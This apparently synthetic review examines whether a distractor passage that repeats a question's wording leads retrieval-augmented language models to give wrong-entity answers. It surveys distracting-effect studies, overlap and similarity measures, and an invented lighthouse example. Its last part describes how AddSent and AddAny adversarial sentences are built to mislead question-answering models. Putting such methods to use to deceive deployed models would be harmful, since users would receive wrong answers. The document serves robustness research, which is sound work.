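# Lexical overlap between question and distractor passage as a predictor of wrong-entity answers

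## Distractor passages and wrong-entity answers

In retrieval-augmented question answering, a language model answers a question using passages that a search system has fetched. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) gave the method its name, and it has since become the usual way to base a model's answers on outside documents. The model need not have memorised a fact to answer correctly, but it can take the wrong name from a passage. For example, when a user asks who designed one building, the model may name the architect of another who is mentioned in one of the passages. One suspected cause is that the misleading passage repeats the question almost word for word, and the model takes the name next to the matching words.

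### From question to answer

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) used a typical set-up in *The Power of Noise*. They split the English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words. A program called a retriever converted each passage *d* and each incoming question *q* into vectors (lists of numbers) and scored their similarity by the dot product, *s*(*q*, *d*) = **q** · **d**. It then passed on the *k* passages with the highest scores, where *k* is a number the system's designer chooses, often five or ten.

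Retrievers that compare vectors this way are called dense. Sparse retrievers, of which BM25 is the best known, score a passage by the words it shares with the question. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and passage together and re-sorts the top of the list.

Software then combines an instruction, the chosen passages and the question into one text, the prompt. In this case, the instruction was to extract an answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) from one of the passages, or to output "NO-RES" if none of them contained the answer. The language model generates its answer one token at a time, each conditioned on all the text before it. Retrieval can greatly improve accuracy. Llama2 with seven billion parameters, now an old and small model, answered 11% of the questions correctly from memory and 56% when the prompt contained the right passage.

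A gold passage is one that contains and supports the correct answer. The prompt does not mark it as such. A distractor passage is any passage in the prompt that does not support the correct answer, whether or not it is related to the question. Cuconasu and colleagues used the term more narrowly, for passages that have high retrieval scores but do not contain the answer, such as a passage about the colour of Joséphine's horse when the question is about the colour of Napoléon's. They classed unrelated passages separately, as "random".

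### Why retrieval brings distractors with it

A retriever returns its *k* best matches whether or not any of them answers the question. If only one passage in the collection holds the answer and *k* is five, at least four of the five passages in the prompt are distractors, and they are the ones the retriever scored as most similar to the question. A larger *k* makes it more likely that the prompt includes the passage with the answer, but it also adds distractors.

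Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how harmful distractor passages are. They gave a model a question with a single irrelevant passage, told it to abstain if the passage held no answer, and defined the distracting effect as the probability that it answered anyway. On average, the effect was largest for the passages the retriever ranked highest, and adding a reranker made the top few more distracting. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, applied the same measure to complete retrieval pipelines. With dense retrievers, more than 60% of questions had at least one passage in the top ten with a distracting effect above 0.8. Pipelines that found gold passages more often also returned distractors that were more harmful.

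The measure is imperfect because it counts any answer, including a correct one that the model remembered. But Amiraz and colleagues also put strongly distracting passages next to the gold passage, where abstaining would be a mistake, and the accuracy of seven models fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. Size only partly protected the models, as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model still dropped from 81.1% to 75.2%.

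Some of the similarity that retrievers reward is literal. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of documents that differed in one trait and found that retrievers gave higher scores to documents that spelled a name exactly as the question did, and to documents that repeated it. It then compared a text that repeated the subject's name but lacked the answer with one that contained the answer among unrelated sentences. None of eight retrievers preferred the text with the answer in more than 8% of 250 pairs. These pairs were deliberately designed to mislead retrievers, so the figure doesn't estimate everyday performance.

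Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) report in *Masking or Mitigating?* that methods that rewrite the question before the search weakened the preference for literal matches by 39% on average.

Retrievers also tend to favour passages that contain a likely answer. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight retrievers, comparing how likely an answer was according to the underlying language model with how high the retriever scored a sentence containing it. The two were positively correlated even when the sentence stated the wrong relation, though the correlations were then modest (0.13 to 0.30). A search for someone's birthplace could therefore return a sentence that gives the likely city as the place where that person died. The test sentences came from templates, so they were more uniform than real passages.

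Retrieved distractors therefore tend to combine the question's words, its subject matter and a plausible name. Amiraz and colleagues argue that irrelevant passages the retriever ranks highly are also likely to mislead the model that writes the answer. Their rankings support this, but don't show which of these features misleads the model.

### What counts as a wrong-entity answer

A wrong-entity answer names the wrong person, place, work or other entity, but one of the right type. This section covers cases where the name comes from a distractor passage. Amiraz and colleagues give a clear example. The question was which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the gold passage gave *Honeysuckle Rose*. A second passage, which a language model had written as a distractor, mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* as the film where people wrongly believe the song first appeared. Falcon-3-3B, a small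 model, answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". It answered correctly when the second passage was instead about other songs by the same singer in other films.

Three other errors look similar in a table of accuracy scores:

- **An answer recalled from training.** The model disregards the passages and gives what it learned earlier, which may be out of date or may always have been wrong. Putting the same question without passages often exposes this.
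- **An invented answer.** The name occurs in none of the passages, and the model did not learn it as a fact either.
- **A wrongful abstention.** The gold passage is in the prompt and the model declines to answer.

The source of a wrong name can be hard to identify, since the name may be both in a passage and in the model's memory. A model can also answer with a wrong name from the prompt when there is no distractor. In an example from Cuconasu and colleagues (2024), a model received only the gold passage and the question of who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo, and it answered "Han Solo". A fair estimate of the errors caused by distractors therefore needs the model's errors with the gold passage alone as a baseline.

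Many experiments report only accuracy, which doesn't distinguish wrong-entity answers from abstentions. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the Llama2 experiment in *The Powerless Noise* and again found that a single distractor sharply reduced accuracy, from 56.5% to 42.8% when the gold passage was next to the question. Some of that drop may be due to abstention. In another run, with the gold passage alone and a looser limit on answer length, 51.7% of Llama2's wrong outputs contained "NO-RES".

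Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, counted abstentions separately from wrong answers. Larger models of that time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, often answered wrongly instead of abstaining when the passages lacked enough information to answer the question. Smaller models often answered wrongly or abstained even when the passages had enough. However, the study counted names from the passages, recalled names and invented names as one category of wrong answers.

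The cleanest separation so far comes from Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which one wrong option, the lure, matched a true statement about another entity, time or place. Two further wrong options appeared in no passage, and a fifth option was to abstain. They looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage, which removes most errors of memory. Six open-weight models then received the misleading statement on its own:

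| Response | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Correct | 56.8% |
| Lure | 29.3% |
| Abstention | 12.2% |
| Another wrong option | 1.7% |

Nearly all the wrong choices matched the passage. OLMo-2-13B chose the lure 73% of the time, while the other models averaged 20.6%. Many of the lures were wages or other values rather than entities, and the models picked from a printed list, so the rates may not hold when models write their own answers.

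In the study by Wang and colleagues, adding the gold passage cut the lure rate to 0.9%, whereas Amiraz and colleagues found losses of 6 to 11 points even with the gold passage present. Much of the difference is probably due to how each study selected its material. Wang and colleagues kept questions the models could already answer and used single statements with an explicit time, place or subject, while Amiraz and colleagues chose the passages that distracted most.

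### One question and four passages

In the invented question "Who designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery?", the content words are *designed*, *lighthouse*, *Port* and *Ellery*.

| Passage | Text | Content words shared |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Ines Calloway drew the plans for the Port Ellery light, which first shone in 1874. | 2 of 4 |
| Same wording, other subject | Tobias Renn designed the lighthouse at Port Averly in 1881. | 3 of 4 |
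| Same topic, other words | Marta Quill tended the beacon above Ellery harbour for thirty years. | 1 of 4 |
| Unrelated | Aldo Fenwick finished a second string quartet in the winter of 1911. | 0 of 4 |

The last column is a crude count of lexical overlap, the share of words or word sequences that a question and a passage have in common. The Averly passage scores higher than the gold passage, which happens easily when the sentence containing the true answer uses different words from the question. Lexical overlap differs from topical relatedness, which is closeness of subject matter regardless of wording. For example, the Quill passage is about the same lighthouse as the question but shares almost none of the question's words.

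The two passages also differ in whether they contain a candidate answer, which is an entity of the type asked for that the passage presents as filling the role in question. Renn is a candidate answer because the passage presents Renn as the lighthouse's designer. Quill is also a person, but her passage describes her as the keeper. If a model answers "Renn" more often than "Quill", the reason may be the shared wording or the fact that only one of the passages names a designer.

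The film example has the same ambiguity. The passage that misled Falcon-3-3B contained the song's title and also linked a film to that song; the harmless one did neither. Fayyaz and colleagues provide some evidence that the candidate answer itself matters. GPT-4o models given the text that repeated the subject's name without any answer were about as accurate as they were without documents. Adding a sentence with a false answer lowered accuracy well below that level.

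### Surface copying or semantic confusion

Suppose the model answers "Tobias Renn". The surface-copying hypothesis is that it found text matching the question's wording, "designed the lighthouse at Port", and output the name beside it. Known components such as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, could take part in this. The semantic-confusion hypothesis is that the model processed the meaning of the sentence and mistook a fact about Port Averly for a fact about Port Ellery. In that case, the error comes from the similarity between the two facts, and the exact wording matters little.

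The two accounts imply different results if the Averly passage is replaced with "The plans for the Port Averly light are Tobias Renn's work of 1881." This paraphrase keeps the meaning and the candidate answer but reduces the number of shared content words from three to one. The model should now answer "Renn" much less often if it copies by surface pattern, but about as often as before if it confuses the two facts. A partial drop would suggest that both processes contribute, provided that the new sentence is as easy to understand as the old one. The test can't remove all surface similarity, because any paraphrase must keep the name *Averly*, which looks rather like *Ellery*.

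Comparisons between related and random documents do not distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predict that related documents will lower accuracy more. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) compared adding documents that "share a topic and vocabulary" with the source to adding random documents of similar length. For gpt-5-mini, the related documents lowered accuracy by 3 points more than the random ones when two were added, and by 4 points more when four were added.

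In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues asked their models in a separate request whether the misleading statement applied to the question. The models correctly rejected it in only 62% of cases. They chose the lure in 66% of the cases where they had accepted the statement, as confusion about meaning would predict, but also in 20% of the cases where they had rejected it, which confusion explains less well. OLMo-2-13B accounted for a large share of these latter cases, and a model that spots a mismatch when asked about it may not check for one while answering. The experiment also did not vary the wording, so it cannot show that copying explains these cases.

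If surface copying causes most wrong-entity answers, counting the words that the question and a passage share could flag risky prompts before the model answers, and rewording the passages might prevent some errors. If semantic confusion causes most of them, that count would miss a paraphrased distractor, and a system would have to check whether each passage is about the same person, place or thing as the question.

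## Measuring shared wording, shared topic and the resulting errors

Researchers count shared words in several ways, and a passage can be close to a question on one count and distant on another. The problem with measures of similarity in meaning is that they also rise when two texts use the same words.

### Counting shared words

The most direct measure is the share of the question's words that occur in the passage. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021), in *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, named it question-context lexical overlap (QCLO):

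QCLO = |*Q* ∩ *P*| / |*Q*|

Here *Q* stands for the words in the question, *P* for the words in the passage, and the bars for the number of words. A value of 1 means the passage contains every word in the question. Shinoda and colleagues kept stop words (very common words such as "the" and "at") because these can also be cues to the answer. Their examples fit the formula only if punctuation marks also count as words. For the question "Aside from recreational use, in what other arena have iPods found use?" they report 4/14, and one of the four matches is the comma.

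They applied QCLO to passages that contain the answer, where a high value helps. BERT-base, a small 2018 model that they trained on reading-comprehension questions, answered 80.7% of the development questions exactly when QCLO was above 0.3, and 72.3% when it was not. The gap was only about two points on the test questions. High overlap in a distractor might likewise make the wrong passage easier to use, and so reduce accuracy.

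Whether lexical overlap is high depends on the questions. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hyperlink-induced Pre-training for Passage Retrieval in Open-domain Question Answering*, found that gold passages contained between 57.5% and 62.8% of the question's tokens in three well-known question sets. A distractor with 60% of the question's tokens therefore overlaps with the question about as much as a typical gold passage does.

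Jaccard similarity divides the shared words by all the distinct words in either text:

*J* = |*Q* ∩ *P*| / |*Q* ∪ *P*|

Neither measure reflects word order. To account for it, researchers count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the general formula for n-gram recall. Here, recall is the number of the question's n-grams that occur in the passage, divided by the number of n-grams in the question. When *n* = 1, this equals QCLO.

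Another measure is the length of the longest word sequence that both texts contain. ROUGE-L, a common score for summaries, allows gaps in this sequence, but an unbroken sequence suits the surface-copying hypothesis better.

### The Port Ellery passages, counted

"Who designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery?" has seven words, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The passage about Port Averly has ten, of which five (*designed*, *the*, *lighthouse*, *at*, *Port*) are also in the question, so QCLO is 5/7. Together the two texts have 7 + 10 − 5 = 12 distinct words, so the Jaccard similarity is 5/12. The five shared words are consecutive and form four of the question's six pairs of adjacent words.

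| Passage | QCLO | QCLO without stop words | Jaccard | Word pairs | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 3/7 = 0.43 | 2/4 | 3/18 = 0.17 | 1/6 | 2 |
| Averly | 5/7 = 0.71 | 3/4 | 5/12 = 0.42 | 4/6 | 5 |
| Averly, paraphrased | 2/7 = 0.29 | 1/4 | 2/17 = 0.12 | 0/6 | 1 |
| Quill | 2/7 = 0.29 | 1/4 | 2/16 = 0.13 | 0/6 | 1 |
| String quartet | 1/7 = 0.14 | 0/4 | 1/18 = 0.06 | 0/6 | 1 |

Removing stop words reduces the string quartet passage's overlap to zero, because its only match is "the", but the order of the passages stays the same. Removing them matters more for the longest run. Without "the" and "at", the Averly run shrinks from five words to three, even though a copying mechanism would match the full phrase.

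Passage length distorts Jaccard similarity. Suppose the Averly passage continues, "Its lamp burned whale oil until electric light replaced it." These ten new words leave QCLO and the longest run unchanged, but Jaccard falls from 5/12 to 5/22, or 0.23. A seven-word question can't score above 7/70 = 0.10 against a passage of 70 distinct words, even if the passage contains all seven.

QCLO has the opposite weakness. Fayyaz and colleagues point out that a longer document is more likely to share words with a question simply because it has more words. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) measured the share of each answer option's tokens that occurred in the article, with articles averaging 5,159 tokens. Picking the option with the highest overlap gave 26.6% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. They compared options with articles, whereas Shinoda and colleagues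 compared questions with passages, so results about "lexical overlap" may concern different pairs of texts.

### Why semantic similarity includes shared words

The usual measure of relatedness is embedding similarity. It compares the vectors (embeddings) of the two texts, as a dense retriever does, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**q**, **p**) = **q** · **p** / (‖**q**‖ ‖**p**‖)

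BERTScore, the measure that Zhang and colleagues proposed, works token by token. A language model assigns each token a vector that depends on the surrounding text. Each token of the question then takes its best match in the passage, and the recall part of the score is the average over the question's *m* tokens:

*R* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(**q**ᵢ, **p**ⱼ)

A precision score does the same from the passage's side, and the final score combines the two.

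If the cosine were 1 for identical words and 0 for all others, *R* would be QCLO. BERTScore is in effect a softer word count, in which "light" can partly match "lighthouse". An identical word in a similar sentence still tends to give the best match, so shared wording raises the score. Shared wording also raises the similarity between whole-text embeddings, which models often compute by averaging token vectors. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) found a moderate to strong correlation between lexical overlap and cosine similarity in both English and Portuguese.

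Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, estimated how much of such scores comes from shared words. They modelled each score as a weighted sum:

score = α · meaning + β · syntax + γ · shared words + δ · word forms + error

People had rated the similarity in meaning, and a program counted the shared words. All the variables were on a common scale, so their weights can be compared.

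| Measure | Sentences | Weight of meaning | Weight of shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Translations | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| BERTScore | Similarity test | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| SBERT embeddings | Translations | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| SBERT embeddings | Similarity test | 0.73 | 0.14 |

BERTScore thus depended mostly on shared words, while SBERT, a model trained to produce sentence embeddings, depended mostly on meaning. The weights come from pairs of single sentences and from models released in 2021 or earlier, so they may differ when a current embedding model compares a question with a passage.

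Kaster and colleagues also tested whether the measures favoured a paraphrase with few shared words or a copy of the original sentence with its nouns shuffled, for example with "lobster dive" changed to "dive lobster". The measures clearly favoured the shuffled copies. On a second set of sentences, where even the paraphrases shared most of their words with the original, the measures slightly favoured the paraphrases. Favouring a shuffled copy is a mistake about meaning, but not necessarily about topic, since a sentence about sharks and lobsters is still about them when its nouns are in the wrong order. Texts on the same topic usually share words, so even a perfect measure of topical relatedness would correlate with lexical overlap.

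Raw scores can also make unrelated texts look similar. Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScores fall in a narrow part of the possible range, so they proposed subtracting a baseline *b*, the average score of random sentence pairs, and dividing by 1 − *b*. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reports BERTScores of 83% to 85% and cosines above 99% between model answers and reference answers that shared hardly any words, and interprets this as high semantic alignment. These scores can't establish high alignment without the scores of random pairs for comparison.

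*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) paired passages written by a language model with retrieved ones and found that the generated passages were more similar to the question in both wording and meaning. On one set of trivia questions, the generated passages had an average Jaccard similarity to the question of 0.37, against 0.18 for the retrieved ones, and a BERTScore of 0.90 against 0.86. Rescaling the BERTScores with a baseline of 0.80, for example, would widen the gap to 0.50 against 0.30. Because the generated passages scored higher on both measures, neither can show whether wording or meaning made a model follow them. The Jaccard values also look too high for the plain formula with passages of about 100 words, so the study may have computed them differently.

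Labels for distractors are no more reliable. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) calls its hard distractors "semantically related", but it selected them with BM25, which matches words. *RaCoT* (2025) describes its distractors as lexically similar to the question but semantically irrelevant. The labels don't show whether the two sets differ in overlap. To compare them, a reader would need each passage's QCLO and an independent judgement of its topic.

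### Whether the distractor offers an answer

Most studies do not control for a third variable, whether the distractor contains a candidate answer. The Averly passage contains one because it names a designer, while the Quill passage does not. The paraphrased Averly passage still names a designer but has the same QCLO as the Quill passage, so comparing these two helps separate the effect of a candidate answer from that of wording, although they also describe different lighthouses.

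The distractors that Amiraz and colleagues generated show how easily this variable changes with the type of passage. Three of their four types mention a wrong answer to the question itself, as a hypothetical, a denial or an uncertain claim. The fourth only has to be on a related topic. But their example of this type, for the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born, gives his eldest son's date of birth, which is a candidate answer of the same kind as Renn. Another passage on a related topic might contain no date.

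The number of candidates matters too. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) kept the task and text length fixed and varied how often the surrounding text gave the target attribute for others, such as other people. The accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell steeply as these statements became more frequent. Statements about the same attribute probably also share wording, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of candidates either.

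### Position, length, retrieval and memory

The position of the gold passage in the prompt affects accuracy regardless of what the distractors contain. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a small open-source model, with the gold passage in three positions. The model was most accurate when the gold passage was next to the question and least accurate when it was between distractors. A distractor placed last may therefore lower accuracy by separating the gold passage from the question. Studies can control for this by keeping positions fixed or randomising them.

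Adding a distractor also makes the prompt longer, which can itself lower accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy usually fell with length even when the added text was only blank space, regardless of the distance between evidence and question. Its prompts ran to thousands of tokens, so the effect of one more 100-word passage is probably small. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026), removing distractors until a quarter of the text remained raised the score of Haiku, Anthropic's small model, from 0.196 to 0.279 on a long-text benchmark. The larger Opus and GPT-5.5 already scored near the maximum. Because the removal also shortened the text, Haiku's gain can't be attributed to fewer distractors alone. *The First Drop of Ink* separates the two effects by keeping the total length fixed and changing only the proportion of hard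 distractors.

Cutting passages to equal length can introduce a new difference between them. *NanoKnow* took a random 200-word extract from each distractor document, and the extract may leave out the sentence that matches the question or names a candidate answer.

Retrieval links several of these variables. Fayyaz and colleagues found that dense retrievers give higher scores to short documents and to those that mention the relevant fact early, so highly ranked and random passages may differ in layout as well as in wording. The retrievers also favored likely answers, more strongly when Avigad and colleagues compared sentences that differed only in the answer, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52. The model that writes the final answer may also assign the same name a high probability, so an error that looks like copying from a highly ranked distractor could partly be a guess the model would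 have made anyway.

Studying only retrieved passages can create a false correlation. A passage that shares few words with the question needs some other strength to reach the top ten, such as a close topic or a likely name. Within that list, low overlap will tend to go with high relatedness, even if the two are uncorrelated in the whole collection. A study that finds low-overlap passages just as harmful as high-overlap ones may be measuring the effect of those other strengths.

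Information a model memorized in training can prevent a wrong answer or cause one. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) split medical answers into separate points of reasoning and found that models overrode the retrieved evidence with memorized information in 28.4% of those points.

Studies deal with this by selecting questions according to whether the model can answer them without passages, but they select in opposite directions. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) uses the set *W* of questions that a model answers correctly without passages. Its Parametric Override Rate is |*E*| / |*W*|, where *E* is the subset of *W* that the model gets wrong when given the passages. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) kept chemistry questions that models had failed without passages. Accuracy was 84.8% normally,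 but 30.9% when the search had settled on a similar but irrelevant group of compounds. Only the first design uses questions where the model has a correct memory that can compete with the distractor, so the two studies' error rates aren't comparable. In the second study, harder questions may also cause both the misguided searches and the wrong answers.

### Why a drop in accuracy is not enough

A model might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly with the gold passage alone and 70 with a distractor added. It could have given the distractor's candidate for all ten lost answers, or abstained on all ten. The total could also stay at 80 despite new wrong-entity answers, if the distractor helped on as many questions as it hurt.

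Sorting errors by type helps only if one type is specific to names taken from a distractor. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) uses a language model to assign each wrong answer to a category. A name taken from a distractor could count as "misinterpretation", which also covers misreadings of the gold passage, or as "abstention failure", which also covers names recalled from training or invented.

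*Sieve and Sage* (2026) shows how hard it is to infer a mechanism from accuracy. It replaced evidence with negated versions and concluded that models tend to rely on lexical overlap and remembered knowledge instead of careful reasoning. It notes that a negated passage has nearly the same names and structure as the gold evidence, so a model may still give the correct entity. Accuracy would then stay high whether the model copied the entity from the passage or ignored the passage and answered from memory.

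A better method is to trace each answer to its source. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* first recorded a model's answer with each of two passages alone, then gave it both and checked which earlier answer it repeated. The study put the passages in random order and kept their average lengths within 3% of each other. To check the role of memory, it selected questions where the model's answer without passages differed from both single-passage answers. In the main results for this subset, at most 2.6% of the final answers matched the one from memory. Scores such as DiffGR and the win rate, which measure how often a model follows one of two conflicting passages, also require matching each answer to a passage. The distracting effect doesn't require this because it only records whether the model answered at all.

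For a distractor with candidate answer *c*, a suitable outcome is the excess wrong-entity rate:

P(answer is *c* | gold and distractor) − P(answer is *c* | gold alone)

The second term removes cases where the model would have named *c* anyway. The check has to accept variants such as "Renn" for "Tobias Renn". *The First Drop of Ink* found that simple string matching missed some correct answers, and used a language model to judge answers instead.

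### The ideal comparison

The ideal experiment would vary overlap and relatedness independently, holding everything else fixed. For the question about Port Ellery, the four distractors could be:

| | High relatedness | Low relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| **High overlap (QCLO 5/7)** | Tobias Renn designed the lighthouse at Port Averly in 1881. | Tobias Renn designed the Lighthouse at Port jigsaw in 1881. |
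| **Low overlap (QCLO 1/7)** | Tobias Renn drew plans for Port Averly's beacon in 1881. | Tobias Renn drew artwork for Port Sunset jigsaws in 1881. |

Each sentence has ten words and begins with the same candidate answer. The gold passage and the distractor would stay in the same positions in the prompt, and the outcome measured would be the excess rate of "Tobias Renn" answers. Later sections report which of these cells each study covers.

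If surface copying were the only cause, the two sentences in the top row would mislead the model equally often, and more often than those below them. If semantic confusion were the only cause, the left column would have the higher rates, with little difference between its two sentences. The effect of overlap is the average difference between the rows:

½ [(*r*₁₁ − *r*₂₁) + (*r*₁₂ − *r*₂₂)]

where *r*₁₂, for example, is the rate for the first row and second column. If the first difference is much larger than the second, wording matters mainly when the topic also matches. The model might, for instance, copy from matching text only in passages that seem relevant.

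Filling all four cells is difficult. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* tried to vary similarity directly, but found it hard to make language models write passages that answered a question but had little similarity to it. Passages with high overlap and low relatedness are unnatural, as the jigsaw sentence shows. An embedding model might still rate that sentence as close to the question because they share words, so human judges would be a better check on relatedness.

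A second set of four passages that name no designer would measure the effect of the candidate answer. The experiment would also need many questions, because wrong-entity answers can be as rare as the 0.9% that Wang and colleagues found when the gold passage is present. Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 questions per cell at the usual 5% significance and 80% power, or fewer if every question appears in all four cells.

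## Adversarial sentences built from the question, 2017 to 2022

Experiments on distractors that repeat a question's wording began before retrieval-augmented generation existed. They tested small extractive neural networks, which read one paragraph and marked the part that answered a question. These models could not abstain or name anything outside the paragraph, so each wrong answer is easy to trace to a place in the text. But the models are long obsolete, and a prompted language model may not fail in the same way, because it writes its own answer and may already know the fact.

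Most of the work used SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The usual score is F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers. It combines precision *P*, the share of the model's words that are in the right answer, with recall *R*, the share of the right answer's words that the model gave:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

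If the right answer is "John Elway" and the model answers only "Elway", precision is 1, recall is ½ and F1 is 0.67. Papers usually report the average F1 across questions, multiplied by 100.

### How AddSent builds a sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, suspected that models reached high scores on SQuAD by matching words. They tested this by adding one sentence to the end of each paragraph while leaving the question and its right answer unchanged. Their main procedure, AddSent, makes the sentence in four steps:

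1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with the nearest word in a table of word vectors. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. The program picks a false answer of the same type as the right one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types with one false answer each, such as "Jeff Dean" for people. The answer in this example gets "Central Park".
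3. About 50 grammar rules turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement. Three others then throw out versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the right answer.

AddSent tries all the approved versions on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder variant, AddOneSent, picks a version at random and needs no access to the model.

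The NBC sentence contains four of the question's seven words, giving it a QCLO of 0.57. Its subject is also similar, because the word vector nearest to a television network's name is likely to be that of another network. For the question "Who designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery?", the procedure might produce "Jeff Dean designed the lighthouse at Port Averly", which is the Averly passage with a different designer.

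### AddAny and the scores

AddAny ignores grammar and meaning. It starts with ten random common words and goes through them one at a time. For each, it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever most lowers the F1 expected from the model's probabilities. The result is gibberish full of question words. AddCommon runs the same search using only common words.

Jia and Liang ran all of these on two architectures, Match-LSTM and BiDAF, each as a single model and as an ensemble (several copies whose predictions are combined).

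| Text added to the paragraph | Match-LSTM ensemble, F1 | BiDAF ensemble, F1 | Average of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 80.0 | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | 41.8 | 46.9 | 43.4 |
| AddSent | 29.4 | 34.2 | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | 51.0 | 52.6 | 46.1 |
| AddAny | 11.7 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

Semantic confusion is a poor explanation for the AddAny result, since ten disconnected words contain no fact that a model could mistake for another. The comparison with AddCommon also points to wording as the cause. The two searches differ only in that AddAny may use the question's words, and using them lowered the models' F1 by another 39 points. However, AddAny tunes its text to one model's probabilities. Text tuned to one of the four models usually left the others with an F1 between 45 and 61, so part of its effect came from quirks of the individual model. AddSent's sentences transferred between models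 much better.

Twelve more published models were tested on AddSent. Across all sixteen, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, with a large drop for every model. The 36.4 is a worst-case figure, because AddSent uses the most harmful of up to five versions of the added sentence. With a randomly chosen version, average F1 was 46.6.

Human scores fell far less than model scores. Crowdworkers scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 89.2 with AddOneSent and 79.5 with AddSent. Most of the AddSent drop comes from the same worst-of-five selection, which gives people several chances to make an ordinary mistake. Only 27.3% of the new human errors were answers from the added sentence.

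The share for the models was 96.6%. This counts only questions that a model had answered exactly right before the sentence was added, so it excludes errors the model would have made anyway. Some of these answers were not the planted one. For example, a model asked how Kenya curbs corruption answered "corruption" after reading "Tanzania is curbing corruption".

Larger pretrained models did better, but their scores still fell a lot. In *TASA*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) saw BERT's score fall from 88.2 to 64.6, and that of SpanBERT, a model trained to represent stretches of text, fall from 94.0 to 79.8. Si, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, adapted AddSent to multiple-choice exam questions. They built sentences by combining altered questions with the exam's own wrong options, and put two into each passage. BERT's accuracy fell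 from 68.5% to 25.5%, about what guessing among four options would give, while ALBERT, the best of the four models, fell from 86.0% to 69.2%. Paid annotators still answered about 90% of a sample correctly.

### When the models resisted

Jia and Liang looked for what the questions that models still answered correctly after the sentence was added had in common. One factor was exact wording shared with the original paragraph. Of the questions the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 41.5% shared a four-word sequence with that paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it failed on.

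Questions of eight words or fewer also made up a larger share of the successes (32.7%) than of the failures (11.8%). Jia and Liang's explanation is that AddSent always changes at least one word. A long question still shares many other words with the added sentence, but in a short one a single replacement may leave the added sentence with little connection to the question.

Both patterns are consistent with a model that tends to choose whichever of two sentences matches the question more closely. If so, a distractor's overlap with the question predicts little unless it is compared with the gold passage's overlap. However, the evidence is correlational, and a question that copies four words in a row from the paragraph is probably easier in other ways too.

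*Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents* (2018) supports the idea that the distractor competes with the right sentence. A model given only the sentence that held the right answer scored 84.2 on the AddSent questions, against 52.6 with the full paragraph, so it could read that sentence well enough when nothing competed with it. When a second trained model selected the sentence, the score rose only to 59.7, so that model also had trouble choosing between the sentences.

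### Which words the model ignored

The overlap counts treat every question word alike. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, measured how much each word contributed to a model's answer. They used integrated gradients, a method that compares the full question with an empty one while the paragraph stays the same. It moves from the empty question *x*′ to the real one *x* in small steps and adds up how strongly the answer's probability *F* responds to each word along the way:

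attributionᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

The word attributions sum to the difference in probability between the real question and the empty one. A word with an attribution near zero barely affected the answer.

Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 100 AddSent items for QANet, which was then among the best models on SQuAD. Added sentences misled the model in two situations. In the first, AddSent had changed a content word that received little or no attribution. QANet gave "Super" little weight in a question about Super Bowl XXIV, so it treated a sentence about "Champ Bowl XXV" as a match. In the second, the question contained a content word that the original paragraph lacked. One question asked about the Panthers' hotel, and the word "hotel" was missing from the original paragraph but appeared in the added sentence "The Vikings stayed at Chicago hotel".

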